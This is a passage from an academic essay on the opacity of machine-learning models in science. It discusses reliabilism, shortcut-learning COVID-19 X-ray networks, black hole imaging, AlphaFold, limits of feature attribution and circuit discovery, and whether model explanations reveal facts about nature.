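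In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises three more general challenges to Durán's view. The first concerns how justification passes from a process to its results and which properties earn the process credit for being reliable. The second is whether a device must have certain features of its own to be reliable, and the third is opacity about errors. The COVID-19 networks illustrate why these matter. A high score seemed to earn them credit for reliability that they didn't deserve. Their dependence on the markers, a feature of the networks themselves, determined where they would fail. And a doctor could not tell from the drop in AUC which patients they would get wrong.

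A reliabilist can accept that internal features make a device reliable and still deny that people must know those features to show that it is reliable. A bridge holds because of its steel, but if loaded trucks have crossed it safely, that is good evidence that it will hold other trucks of that weight. Knowing the internal features matters most when people want to go beyond what they have tested. An engineer who wants to know whether the bridge will hold in a much colder winter has to know something about the steel.

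### Opaque tools with independent checks

Scientists can often avoid the problem by not relying on the network alone. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Eamon Duede uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. He argues that opacity does no harm if the network contributes only to discovery. In one of his examples, from mathematics, researchers trained a network to predict one property of knots from several others, used its success to guess at a connection between them, and then proved a theorem. The theorem depends only on the proof, which readers can check without knowing about the network.

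Duede's argument is convincing for ideas that scientists later test, but it doesn't cover ideas that the network never suggests. If a network screens a million compounds and picks out 100 for the laboratory, experiments will show which of the 100 work, but nobody will learn about a good drug among the other 999,900. The networks that physicists considered for sorting particle collisions would have had the same problem. A laboratory can reduce the problem by testing a random sample of the rejected compounds.

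When the network's output is itself the result, Duede is more cautious about justifying trust in it by comparison with other things scientists trust. He argues that the grounds for trusting instruments differ from the grounds for trusting experts, and that trust in deep learning reduces to neither. He doesn't deny that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning. But if he is right, comparing a network to a microscope or a doctor does not settle how scientists should test it.

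Doboszewski and Elder propose an answer for black hole imaging. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world into something like a single dish the size of the Earth. The dishes are few and far apart, so there are large gaps in the data, and many different images would fit the data. Algorithms fill the gaps using general assumptions, for example that the image is fairly smooth. This work is slow (the collaboration's 2024 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used data from 2018), and machine learning could speed it up considerably as more telescopes join.

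Doboszewski and Elder's model for safe use is a search for asteroids in the archive of the Hubble Space Telescope. More than 11,000 volunteers first found 1,488 asteroid trails in the images. Researchers used these to train a network, which then searched the whole archive and found 2,487 more candidates. The researchers examined these and confirmed 1,701. Doboszewski and Elder see no need to know how the network recognised a trail. But the researchers rejected about a third of its candidates, so the published list is trustworthy mainly because people checked it. Checking the candidates also could not reveal which trails the network had missed.

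Doboszewski and Elder set four conditions for trusting an opaque method:

1. *Varied training data.* The data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities. In one cosmological study, a network estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10% from a single galaxy, but it failed on galaxies that came from a different simulation program.
2. *Tracking of bias.* Researchers must keep track of the biases that their choices in building the method might introduce, and go on doing so as they use it.
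3. *Tests on familiar ground.* They must first test the method where they already have evidence from other sources.
4. *Agreement with independent methods.* Its results must match those of methods that do not share its assumptions.

The first three conditions are enough for familiar work, such as observing the same two black holes at the same resolution every year. For anything new, such as a sharper image, Doboszewski and Elder also require the fourth. They see little reason to insist on an explainable method when the conditions hold.

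Doboszewski and Elder apply the conditions strictly to PRIMO, a method that learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and produced an image of the one in M87 about twice as sharp as the original. They would not rely on the extra detail, because no other method can confirm it. PRIMO's simulations also assumed a mass for the black hole that came partly from the original image, so agreement between the two images would be weaker evidence than it seems.

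The COVID-19 networks would have failed the first condition, because their training data included almost no sick and healthy patients from the same place. But their developers could easily have believed that they met the third, since they had tested the networks on thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses. Whether the developers would have been right depends on whether the familiar domain is "chest X-rays" or "chest X-rays from these sources". Doboszewski and Elder acknowledge that it can be hard to say what counts as a new domain.

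### The opaque simulations

Doboszewski and Elder worry most about opacity that comes from simulations rather than machine learning. Astronomers learn about a black hole's physics by comparing its image with simulations of hot, magnetised gas falling towards it. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the collaboration listed 11 observed facts that a good simulation should reproduce, including the source's size and how much its brightness varies. None of the standard simulations reproduced all 11. Six less conventional ones did at first, but each failed at least one test when the team ran it for longer.

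The collaboration could not tell why. The simulations may leave out some of the physics, one of the measurements may be wrong, or the numerical methods may be at fault. Doboszewski and Elder call the simulations opaque because scientists can't determine which assumptions are responsible for their successes and failures. This opacity is harmful even though every equation in the program is known. The problem also spreads to any network trained on the simulations, which will learn their mistakes. The simulations of the black hole in M87 are less of a concern because a clear group of them matches the observations.

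The network that found asteroid trails was useful without an explanation because people could check what it found. But the simulations of Sagittarius A* failed their tests, and scientists now need to understand them to improve them. The same was true of the COVID-19 networks after they failed on images from elsewhere. An outside test can show that a model doesn't work, but it may not show its developers what to change.

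### Protein structures and drug approvals

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, is probably the best example of an opaque model that earned trust through testing. Every two years, a competition called CASP asks competitors to predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so neither the developers nor their models can have learned the answers in advance. In 2020, the second version of AlphaFold placed the main chain of a typical protein to within about 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of an atom. The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms.

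AlphaFold also gives each part of its prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100. The network's method for computing this score is no easier to follow than its method for making the prediction, but researchers can check the score against experiments. In general, parts with high scores are more accurate, and very low scores often mark stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. The score therefore gives a biologist evidence about the particular part she is interested in, which an average success rate could not. The COVID-19 networks also produced very confident outputs, but nobody could rely on that confidence in a new hospital.

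Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with data from X-ray crystallography and found that many matched closely, but some parts with very high confidence scores were clearly wrong. They recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses. AlphaFold 2 also ignores drugs and other molecules that may be attached to a protein, and it usually predicts only one shape for proteins that switch between two. Blind trials are not well suited to finding such faults, because they use proteins whose shapes experimenters have managed to determine. Biologists found these faults by comparing predictions with experiments, which they could do without knowing how the network works.

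The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a similar approach to evidence from AI in January 2025, when it published draft guidance on how companies should justify using AI models in applications for drug approval. A company would first state the question the model helps to answer and the model's exact role. It would then assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. Finally, it would plan how to establish that the model is credible in that role, carry out the plan, document the results, and decide whether the model is good enough.

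In one of the draft's examples, a company wants a model to decide which patients can go home after a dose of a drug with a life-threatening side effect and which must stay in hospital for monitoring. The risk is high because a mistake could kill someone and the model alone determines who goes home. The draft calls for details of the model's design, its training data and its performance on separate test data, with more evidence for riskier uses. It doesn't require the company to explain each output. It doesn't cover models that companies use only to discover drugs, which fits Duede's distinction, since any drug discovered this way still has to go through trials.

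The draft doesn't fully support Durán, because the FDA wants to know what is in the model and where its data came from, partly so that it can judge whether the tests were the right ones. Schmidt and Blatt want certifiers to have similar information. A regulator who knew that all the positive X-rays came from journals and websites would have had no reason to treat a score of 0.992 as evidence of reliability.

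### When tests from outside are enough

A test can justify relying on a model's predictions if the test cases resemble those the model will be used on. Buijsman asks how wide a range of cases the test should cover, and a practical answer for a hospital is the patients it expects to see. The test images should then come from hospitals that supplied no training data, and each hospital should have X-rayed its sick and healthy patients over the same period and with the same machines. The developers of many COVID-19 networks instead set aside a random part of the original collection for testing, which meets neither requirement.

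The test also has to be large enough to detect serious errors. If a model makes no serious errors in *n* independent cases, one can be 95% confident only that its true rate of such errors is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 cases without a serious error. DeGrave's first collection included only 262 patients with COVID-19. When a large enough test is impossible, something else has to catch the errors, such as a second method, an experiment or a doctor who examines the patient before acting.

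Finally, someone has to notice when conditions differ from those in which a model was tested. A hospital that buys new scanners can retest the model on its own patients, but astronomers who want to see finer detail than any telescope has shown have no known cases to test it on. If they also have no independent method to check the result, the model's good record on familiar cases gives them little reason to believe the new detail. They would need to know what the model relies on to judge whether that still applies.

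## Whether explanations are true of the model, and whether they can be complete

To find out what a network relies on, researchers usually apply a post-hoc method and hope that the explanation it produces is faithful to the network. Rudin argued that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. Several mathematical results show more exactly which questions the common methods get wrong, and why.

A faithful explanation can still be incomplete, which matters to anyone who wants an AI system's reasoning "in full". Researchers who study the insides of networks have begun to measure how much their explanations leave out, and for large models it is a lot.

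### What an attribution score measures

A *feature attribution* method gives each input a number for its share in a particular output. The best-known one, SHAP, uses an idea from game theory. Suppose the chemist's network looks at only two properties of a compound, whether it has a certain ring of atoms and whether it carries an electric charge. The network gives a score of 8 to compounds with both, 2 to compounds with only the ring, and 0 to all others. If the four combinations are equally common, the average score is 2.5. SHAP explains a score of 8 in three steps:

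1. Start from the average and take the ring into account first. Compounds with the ring average 5, so the ring adds 2.5. The charge then adds 3, which brings the score to 8.
2. Do the same in the other order. The charge raises the average from 2.5 to 4, which adds 1.5, and the ring then adds 4.
3. Average the two results for each property. The ring gets 3.25 and the charge gets 2.25.

The two attributions add up to 5.5, exactly how far this compound's score is above the average. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) call this property "completeness" in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, though a method can have it without explaining everything a model does. SHAP has this property, and so does Integrated Gradients, one of the methods used in the pancreas study. Both methods are also *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets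 the same attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

The attributions divide up the score's distance from the average, but they don't measure the effect of changing the molecule. If the chemist removed the ring, the score would fall by 8, and if she removed the charge, it would fall by 6.

### Opposite models with the same score

The difference can be large enough to make an attribution useless. Suppose a model has one input, which takes the values 0 to 4 with equal probability. The table gives the outputs of three such models.

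| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Model B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

When the input is 2, all three models output 3. Each model's average output is 2, and the model has only one input, so that input's attribution is 3 − 2 = 1 in each case. But if the input rises to 3, model A's output rises to 4, model B's drops to 0 and model C's doesn't change. Interpreting the positive attribution as "more of this input means more output" would be correct only for model A.

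Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any case and any score. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some model has both, because one can adjust the model's outputs far from the case until the average comes out right. A researcher who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell a rising model from a falling one. If her test correctly identifies every rising model at least 80% of the time, it will also misclassify some falling models as rising at least 80% of the time. She would do as well by ignoring the attribution and answering "rising" at random in 80% of cases.

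The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the case, and the data used for the average must include some values outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way near the case and follow a few straight segments elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and for them the attribution does reveal the direction.

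A theorem about the worst model in a large class may not matter much in practice, since nobody trains networks to mislead people about their attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For a sample of cases, they used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They then checked these judgements by running the networks on slightly changed inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the case did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test was harsh because it treated single pixels as features, whereas a pathologist would ask about a whole region.

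Scientists draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer drug trials, published in *Nature* in 2021, which concluded that rules with SHAP scores near zero had no effect on the trial's overall result. The conclusion may well be true of those trials, but it doesn't follow from the scores. If the outputs in the table above were 4, 0, 2, 4 and 0, an input of 2 would score zero, even though a step in either direction changes the output by 2.

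As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs to find out. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5% ever moves the output by more than 1%, and assume the output can't change faster than the feature does. By their formula, five runs with random changes would be enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time. For ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, it would take about 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features.

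DeGrave and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they swapped the letters between X-rays. They needed it because the theorem applies to the method that produced their maps.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Researchers often average attributions over many cases to rank a model's inputs by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show in *The Attribution Impossibility* that such a ranking can't be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are correlated. A ranking is *faithful* if it puts one input above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. It is *stable* if it stays the same when someone retrains the model from a different random starting point, and *complete*, in yet another sense of the word, if it ranks every pair of inputs without ties.

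Their example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. The two are closely correlated, so a model can get much the same information from either. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies mainly on income, and another produces an equally good model that relies mainly on the ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it puts income first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second. The proof requires only that two such models exist.

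How much this matters depends on how often retraining reverses a ranking. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they think the true share is probably higher because their survey would have missed many cases. But the imbalance within a single model is often modest. For models made of many small decision trees, their idealised formula implies that if two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the one the model happens to use first gets about 5.3 times the importance of the other, but in their experiments the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5.

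The recommended remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their attributions, which cuts reversals to below 1%. Interchangeable inputs then come out as tied, so the ranking is no longer complete. This seems a small loss, since reporting that the model can use either input is more accurate than arbitrarily ranking one above the other. The result also doesn't show that a ranking is wrong about the model it came from. An auditor examining one particular credit model can ignore how another training run would have turned out.

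### When an explanation rules something out

People usually want an explanation of one decision to help them predict others. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) makes this a minimum requirement. Many different models could have produced the output an applicant received. The paper calls an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of decisions about other applicants that the output alone left open.

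Whether an explanation tells its recipient anything about the rest of the model depends on what she already knows about it. If she knows that the model is a straight line, its output and slope at one point determine everything else about it. But if the line may have wiggles too small to see on a graph, the slope at one point may just be the slope of a wiggle, and she learns nothing about any other applicant. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several popular methods. SHAP, for example, is uninformative about decision trees unless she knows a limit on their depth. Explaining several decisions doesn't help, because a complex enough model can fit any finite number of explanations and still do anything elsewhere.

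They also consider *counterfactual* explanations, which describe a changed version of the case that would have led to a different decision. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income £4,000 higher. If this is provably the smallest change that would have worked, she knows that every smaller change would have failed. The programs that banks could use in practice search for a small change but don't guarantee that it is the smallest. Without that guarantee, and without some limit on the model's complexity, she learns only how the model would treat one imaginary applicant.

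These results can matter in practice even though every real model has some limit on its complexity. A tree with a depth of 20 can have about a million leaves, and the proof that SHAP is informative about such trees works by considering more cases than the tree has leaves, which is little help to a doctor with one patient. However, Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative only if it rules something out with certainty. Training makes some models much more likely than others, so an explanation that rules out nothing may still be good evidence. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. When more is at stake, they suggest accompanying the explanation with information about the model's complexity or stability.

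This is close to Rudin's view that people should use simple models in the first place. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use her dilemma about exact explanations to argue that such explanations are paradoxical, because a black box with a completely faithful explanation would no longer be a black box. They would rather have qualified experts verify a system's predictions. But a model can stop being a black box once someone works out how it operates, and their own definition includes models that are only "temporarily" opaque. Their argument shows that a perfect explanation would end a model's opacity, which is the goal of people who look for one.

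### The difficulty of finding exact explanations

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what computations a trained network carries out. They often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that can produce a certain behaviour when they switch off the rest. The whole network trivially meets this definition, so a useful circuit has to be small.

Finding the smallest one is a very large search. A network with only 100 units has about 10³⁰ possible subsets of units, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that there is probably no good shortcut. They show that the problem is *NP-hard*. This means that a method that was fast for every network would also give fast methods for a huge family of other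 problems, in logic, scheduling and elsewhere, for which computer scientists have looked for decades without success. Almost all of them believe that no such method exists. ("Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.)

That result is for a circuit that reproduces the network's output on one input. Such a circuit is easy to check by running it. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on all inputs is harder still, since nobody knows a fast way even to check a proposed answer. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why some circuits match a network on the researchers' examples but fail on others. Restricting the problem to networks with few layers doesn't make it easy, and no fast method is guaranteed to find a circuit close to the smallest size.

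Exact explanations in terms of inputs raise similar difficulties. Suppose a model predicts flu if a patient has at least two of fever, cough and aches. For a patient with all three, fever and cough are enough to settle the prediction, with or without aches. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study how hard it is to find the smallest set of inputs that settles a prediction. This is easy with three symptoms, but with 30 more yes-or-no inputs, there are about a billion combinations that might overturn the prediction.

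The problem can be hard even for models that people consider readable. For a decision tree, finding the smallest set that settles one prediction is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose answers are easy to check. For a linear model, that task is easy, but finding the smallest set that settles all its predictions is hard. Adolfi and colleagues show that explaining a single prediction this way is also hard for neural networks, including those with only one hidden layer.

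The decision tree shows how little these results may matter. A doctor can follow the branches that a patient's case took and list the questions along the way. The answers determine the prediction, so she has an exact explanation within a minute. It may be longer than necessary, and proving that no shorter one exists could be very hard, but that probably doesn't matter to her.

Circuits have comparable shortcuts. Researchers can remove units one at a time until the network's output changes, and put the last one back. For a network of 100 units, this takes at most 100 runs. The remaining circuit still produces the output, and the researchers know at least one unit it needs, though others may contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits *quasi-minimal*, and suggest that current programs for finding circuits sometimes give good results because they solve this easier problem.

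NP-hardness means that no fast method works for every possible network, but trained networks are a small and unusual subset. People routinely solve large NP-hard problems when the cases have helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues note that the search for a circuit on one input can be turned into a standard logic problem for which reasonably good programs already exist. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about finding circuits automatically with provable guarantees. Adolfi and colleagues say their results "should not paralyze" attempts to interpret networks, but they are not especially optimistic, because they think the experiments so far give little sign that trained networks have the structure that would make the general problem easy.

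### How much of a large model researchers have explained

Some of the most detailed figures come from *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic. Because single units often respond to several unrelated things, the team trained a "replacement model" to imitate much of the original using millions of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Features are easier to interpret than units because each tends to respond to one recognisable thing. For a given text, the team could then graph how features influence one another and, eventually, the model's choice of the next word.

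The replacement is imperfect. It used 10 million features for an experimental 18-layer model and had a reconstruction error of 11.5%, relative to the signals it was reproducing. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features. These errors add up as signals pass through the layers. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, an online summary of the research, the largest replacement model gave the same most likely next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50% of prompts.

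To explain a particular output, the team adds the missing amounts back in as error terms, so that the totals come out right. Nobody knows what those terms represent. The team found that 61% of the influence from the input to the output passes only through features, compared with 37% for an earlier type of replacement that imitated each layer separately. The method has improved a lot, but about two fifths of the influence still passes through something unexplained. A later post, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, reviewed attempts to find out what similar error terms do and proposed another experiment.

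Even 61% is an overestimate of how much anyone understands. A mechanism called attention determines which earlier words a language model draws on, and the graphs take its results as given. Someone also has to look at each feature and decide what it stands for. And each graph covers only one prompt, so even a complete graph would not explain the model.

A model may not use all its parts on every input, which could make a complete explanation easier. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate how well a part of a given size can approximate a model's full output. In a variety of language models, they found that the computation has two phases, and that a small part, mostly in the early layers, can partly approximate the full output. If the part that matters for a given input is small, there is less to explain, although a small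 part of a model with billions of weights may still be far too large to read.

Published circuits vary in quality. In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reported testing whether each of six circuits from earlier papers preserved the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour was confined to that circuit, and whether the circuit contained anything unnecessary. Circuits that people had built into a model did well, but those that researchers had discovered in trained models met the criteria only "to varying degrees".

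Several research groups, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since collaborated to replicate and extend the work on tracing circuits. In their joint report, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the field to biology, because both study complex systems whose mechanisms nobody designed. The comparison suggests that an explanation need not be complete to count as science. Biologists can explain in detail how a cell copies its DNA without having a complete account of the cell, and few people would deny that their explanation is science.

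### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a complete explanation might not be the only one. For example, a network that answers "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on might check whether at least one is on and then rule out the case where both are. Or it might check for "first on, second off" and "first off, second on", and answer "yes" if it finds either. Both methods always give the same answers, so nobody could tell them apart without looking inside the network.

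In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the model, layer by layer. They think every network that has learned general patterns contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, and that researchers should try to extract it.

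Looking inside a network doesn't always show which explanation of it is true. In work on small networks, researchers changed the values inside a network and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network were running a proposed algorithm. More than one algorithm could pass this test perfectly. Even a single algorithm sometimes seemed to fit several parts of the network equally well. Some researchers conclude that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets them predict and control the network. Others feel they haven't understood a network if a different explanation fits it just as well.

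Standard tests of circuits have the same weakness. Niels and Iván show in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that a circuit can pass well-known tests for being faithful, complete and minimal while containing a smaller circuit that also passes them. This can happen because the usual test of minimality only checks whether each component makes a difference when some of the others are missing. Two components that do the same job can both pass, although the circuit needs only one.

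Explanations in terms of inputs can be even more numerous. The flu patient with all three symptoms has three equally short explanations, since any two symptoms settle the prediction. Bassan and colleagues point out that the number of such explanations for a single prediction can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. By contrast, only one set of inputs settles all of a model's predictions and contains no unnecessary inputs. For the flu model, that set is all three symptoms, but it explains less about why this patient got this prediction.

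Having several explanations isn't necessarily a problem. "She has a fever and a cough" and "she has a cough and aches" are both true of the patient. Problems arise when someone presents one of them as the reason and readers infer that nothing else would have been enough.

### Whether a full explanation is possible

A printout of a network's calculations is easy to get but explains almost nothing to a scientist. Finding an explanation that is provably the shortest one to hold for every input is infeasible for large networks in general, assuming that NP-hard problems can't be solved efficiently, as nearly all computer scientists believe. Scientists rarely need such an explanation, however. When people demand a full explanation, they usually mean something in between, an account that a person can follow and that leaves out nothing important.

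Nobody has produced such an account for a large model or shown that one is impossible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that mechanistic interpretability depends on an unproved conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weaker form holds that humans could understand most of what matters in the behaviour of systems like these, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", ideas that no one could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the argument for the conjecture to future work.

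A complete explanation of a model may also have to be very long. An explanation can be much shorter than what it explains only if there are regularities to describe. A network that predicts the motion of a pendulum may have learned something equivalent to a short formula. But a language model has also memorised a vast number of separate facts, and an account of all of them would be at least as long as an encyclopedia. No advance in method would make it short enough for one person to take in.

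How complete an explanation must be also depends on what it is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying from the field, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." An engineer who wants to adjust a model's behaviour can leave more of it unexplained than a regulator who wants a guarantee that the model will never do something dangerous. The two fifths missing from the circuit graphs could contain the mechanism for the dangerous behaviour the regulator wants to rule out.

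The work of explaining large language models is therefore unfinished, and no one knows whether it can be finished. A journal that required a full explanation today would have to reject every result that depends on a large network. But it could reasonably require answers to narrower questions, such as whether a model's diagnosis changes when someone covers the lettering on an X-ray.

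## Whether an explanation of a model tells us about nature

Suppose the chemist's network predicts well, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies on a certain ring of atoms. That is a fact about the network, but she wants to conclude something about nature, that the ring kills the bacterium. Most of the philosophers who have examined this step think she needs more than predictions and an explanation, however accurate and faithful they are. They disagree about whether she should look for it in the world or in the model.

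### Evidence that links a model to the world

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with a network is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity. Her first example, the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, is one that anyone can follow. Coins of two types sit on a checkerboard, and the player moves a coin to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. After enough moves the two types end up in separate areas, even though the rule lets a coin stay when most of its neighbours are of the other type.

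The model shows how a city could become segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. Philosophers call this a *how-possibly* explanation. A *how-actually* explanation would show that real cities became segregated this way, which requires evidence that people really move for such reasons. Researchers tested this about twenty years later and found some limited evidence for it, though they learned nothing new about the model itself.

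Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she regards as equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous. Doctors know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong, at least for the mostly white patients whose moles the network learned from. If the network has picked up on a new visual pattern, doctors have a good idea how to investigate it.

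Another model, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Its builders at Mount Sinai in New York used the records of about 700,000 people and tested its predictions of 78 conditions on 76,214 of those people. Deep Patient was 15% more accurate than earlier methods, but it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The builders suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about who will develop the disease. If they were right, the network partly relied on doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan thinks Deep Patient so far offers only possible explanations of disease, though ones worth investigating.

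The link is weakest for a network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Shown five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it told them apart 91% of the time, compared with 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that traces sexual orientation to hormones before birth. But they also noted that many of the features it used reflected grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones.

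The three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they help anyone understand, so Sullivan concludes that the difference must come from the links. Doboszewski and Elder build on this idea in their work on black hole images. They also cite the philosopher Helen Meskhidze, who argues that cosmologists gain understanding from machine learning when they use it alongside ordinary simulations, because those simulations rest on physics that cosmologists already understand.

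### How much of the model one has to understand

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree that links matter, but they point out that Sullivan's comparison can't show that opacity is unimportant. If a gardener gives three plants the same small amount of water and different amounts of light, she may learn that light matters, but she can't conclude that the plants have enough water.

Räz and Beisbart also reject one of Sullivan's analogies. A climate program may have to calculate factorials, such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. There are several ways to program this, and a climate scientist can use the program to understand the climate without knowing which one it uses. Sullivan thinks the unknown details of a neural network are often just as harmless. Räz and Beisbart reply that everyone involved knows what a factorial is, but nobody has a short description of the function that a trained network computes.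 Their example is a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. Even if every pixel is black or white, there are about 10²³⁶ possible images. People know how the network classifies the images they have tried, and that it usually classifies them correctly.

Their main argument is that nobody fully understands why deep networks do well on new cases. In a 2017 experiment, computer scientists randomly reassigned the labels on training images. The networks still learned to give the "right" label for nearly every training image, which they could only have done by memorising them. Yet the same kinds of network, trained on the true labels, did well on images they had never seen, so they must have learned something more general. Machine learning theory couldn't explain the difference then and still can't explain it fully. A scientist who doesn't know why her network succeeds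 can't rule out that it succeeds for reasons unrelated to how the phenomenon works.

Sullivan could answer that this is link uncertainty under another name. Räz and Beisbart accept that the two overlap, but they draw the opposite lesson. When researchers find out which features a network combines and how, what they learn about the network also helps them judge how it is connected to the world. For example, the discovery that the COVID-19 networks relied on the letters at the edge of an X-ray showed that their link to the disease was bad.

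The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Sullivan never said that scientists could understand a phenomenon with a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. In a later paper, she writes that the model's link to its target and the higher-level features it relies on matter, but the details of its workings don't. Räz and Beisbart grant that networks can suggest hypotheses and reveal correlations even if people understand the networks no better than they do now, and deny only that this explains the phenomenon. The remaining question is whether current methods identify those higher-level features well enough. Sullivan relied on heat maps of images, and the record of such maps since then supports her critics.

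In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) argues that Sullivan overstates how far these models explain anything, even in the how-possibly sense. She compares them to *phenomenological models*, which summarise observations without giving the mechanism behind them. A table of tides worked out from old harbour records is a simple example. The table is firmly connected to the sea because it comes from measurements of it, but a reader could use it for years without learning that the Moon affects the tides. Jensen instead describes the problem as *mechanism uncertainty*. This fits Deep Patient rather well, since its predictions are connected to real patients but we don't know what causes the connections it found.

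### Two good checks that leave a gap

Oh and Jin explain why better models and better explanations would not be enough to close the gap. A reliability check compares the model's outputs with outcomes in the world, and a faithfulness check compares the explanation with the model. A claim that the ring kills the bacterium is about what they call the structure of the phenomenon, meaning its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. Neither check uses that structure as an input, so they conclude that no combination of the two results can establish such a claim. They support this with three cases, each showing broader agreement between the model and the world than the one before.

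In the first case, the COVID-19 networks used shortcuts that failed on images from other hospitals. In the second, a shortcut works everywhere that anyone can test it. Oh and Jin suggest the example of how patients are positioned for the X-ray. Suppose staff at every hospital position very sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that detects the position could then do as well on every available test as one that detects disease in the lungs.

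| Patient | Network that uses the lungs | Network that uses the position |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, in the usual position for sick patients | COVID-19 | COVID-19 |
| Healthy, in the usual position for healthy patients | No COVID-19 | No COVID-19 |
| Sick, in the usual position for healthy patients | COVID-19 | No COVID-19 |

If patients of the third kind never turn up, the two networks give the same answers for everyone, so they get the same score on every test. Adding hospitals doesn't help. Either the new hospital has a patient of the third kind and the shortcut fails, as in the first case, or it has no such patient and its results are as uninformative as the old ones.

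To settle whether the network is detecting disease or the position in which patients were X-rayed, researchers have to deliberately find or create a case that separates the two. They could edit an X-ray to add signs of disease without changing the position, but they would need to know what the disease looks like. Or they could look for a ward where staff X-ray everyone in the same position, but they would need to know how the ward works. They can't learn these facts about the world from the network's score or from an explanation of the network.

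The explanation is still useful here. If it is faithful, it will show that one of the networks relies on the patient's position, and any radiologist can then object that position isn't a symptom. She might never have thought of the problem without the explanation, but she recognises it because she knows about X-rays. The chemist is worse off. If the explanation of her network identifies a ring of atoms, she may have no idea whether the ring is more like a diseased lung or more like the patient's position.

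### Perfect predictions from different insides

Oh and Jin's third case involves no shortcut. Two models match the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one works the way the phenomenon does.

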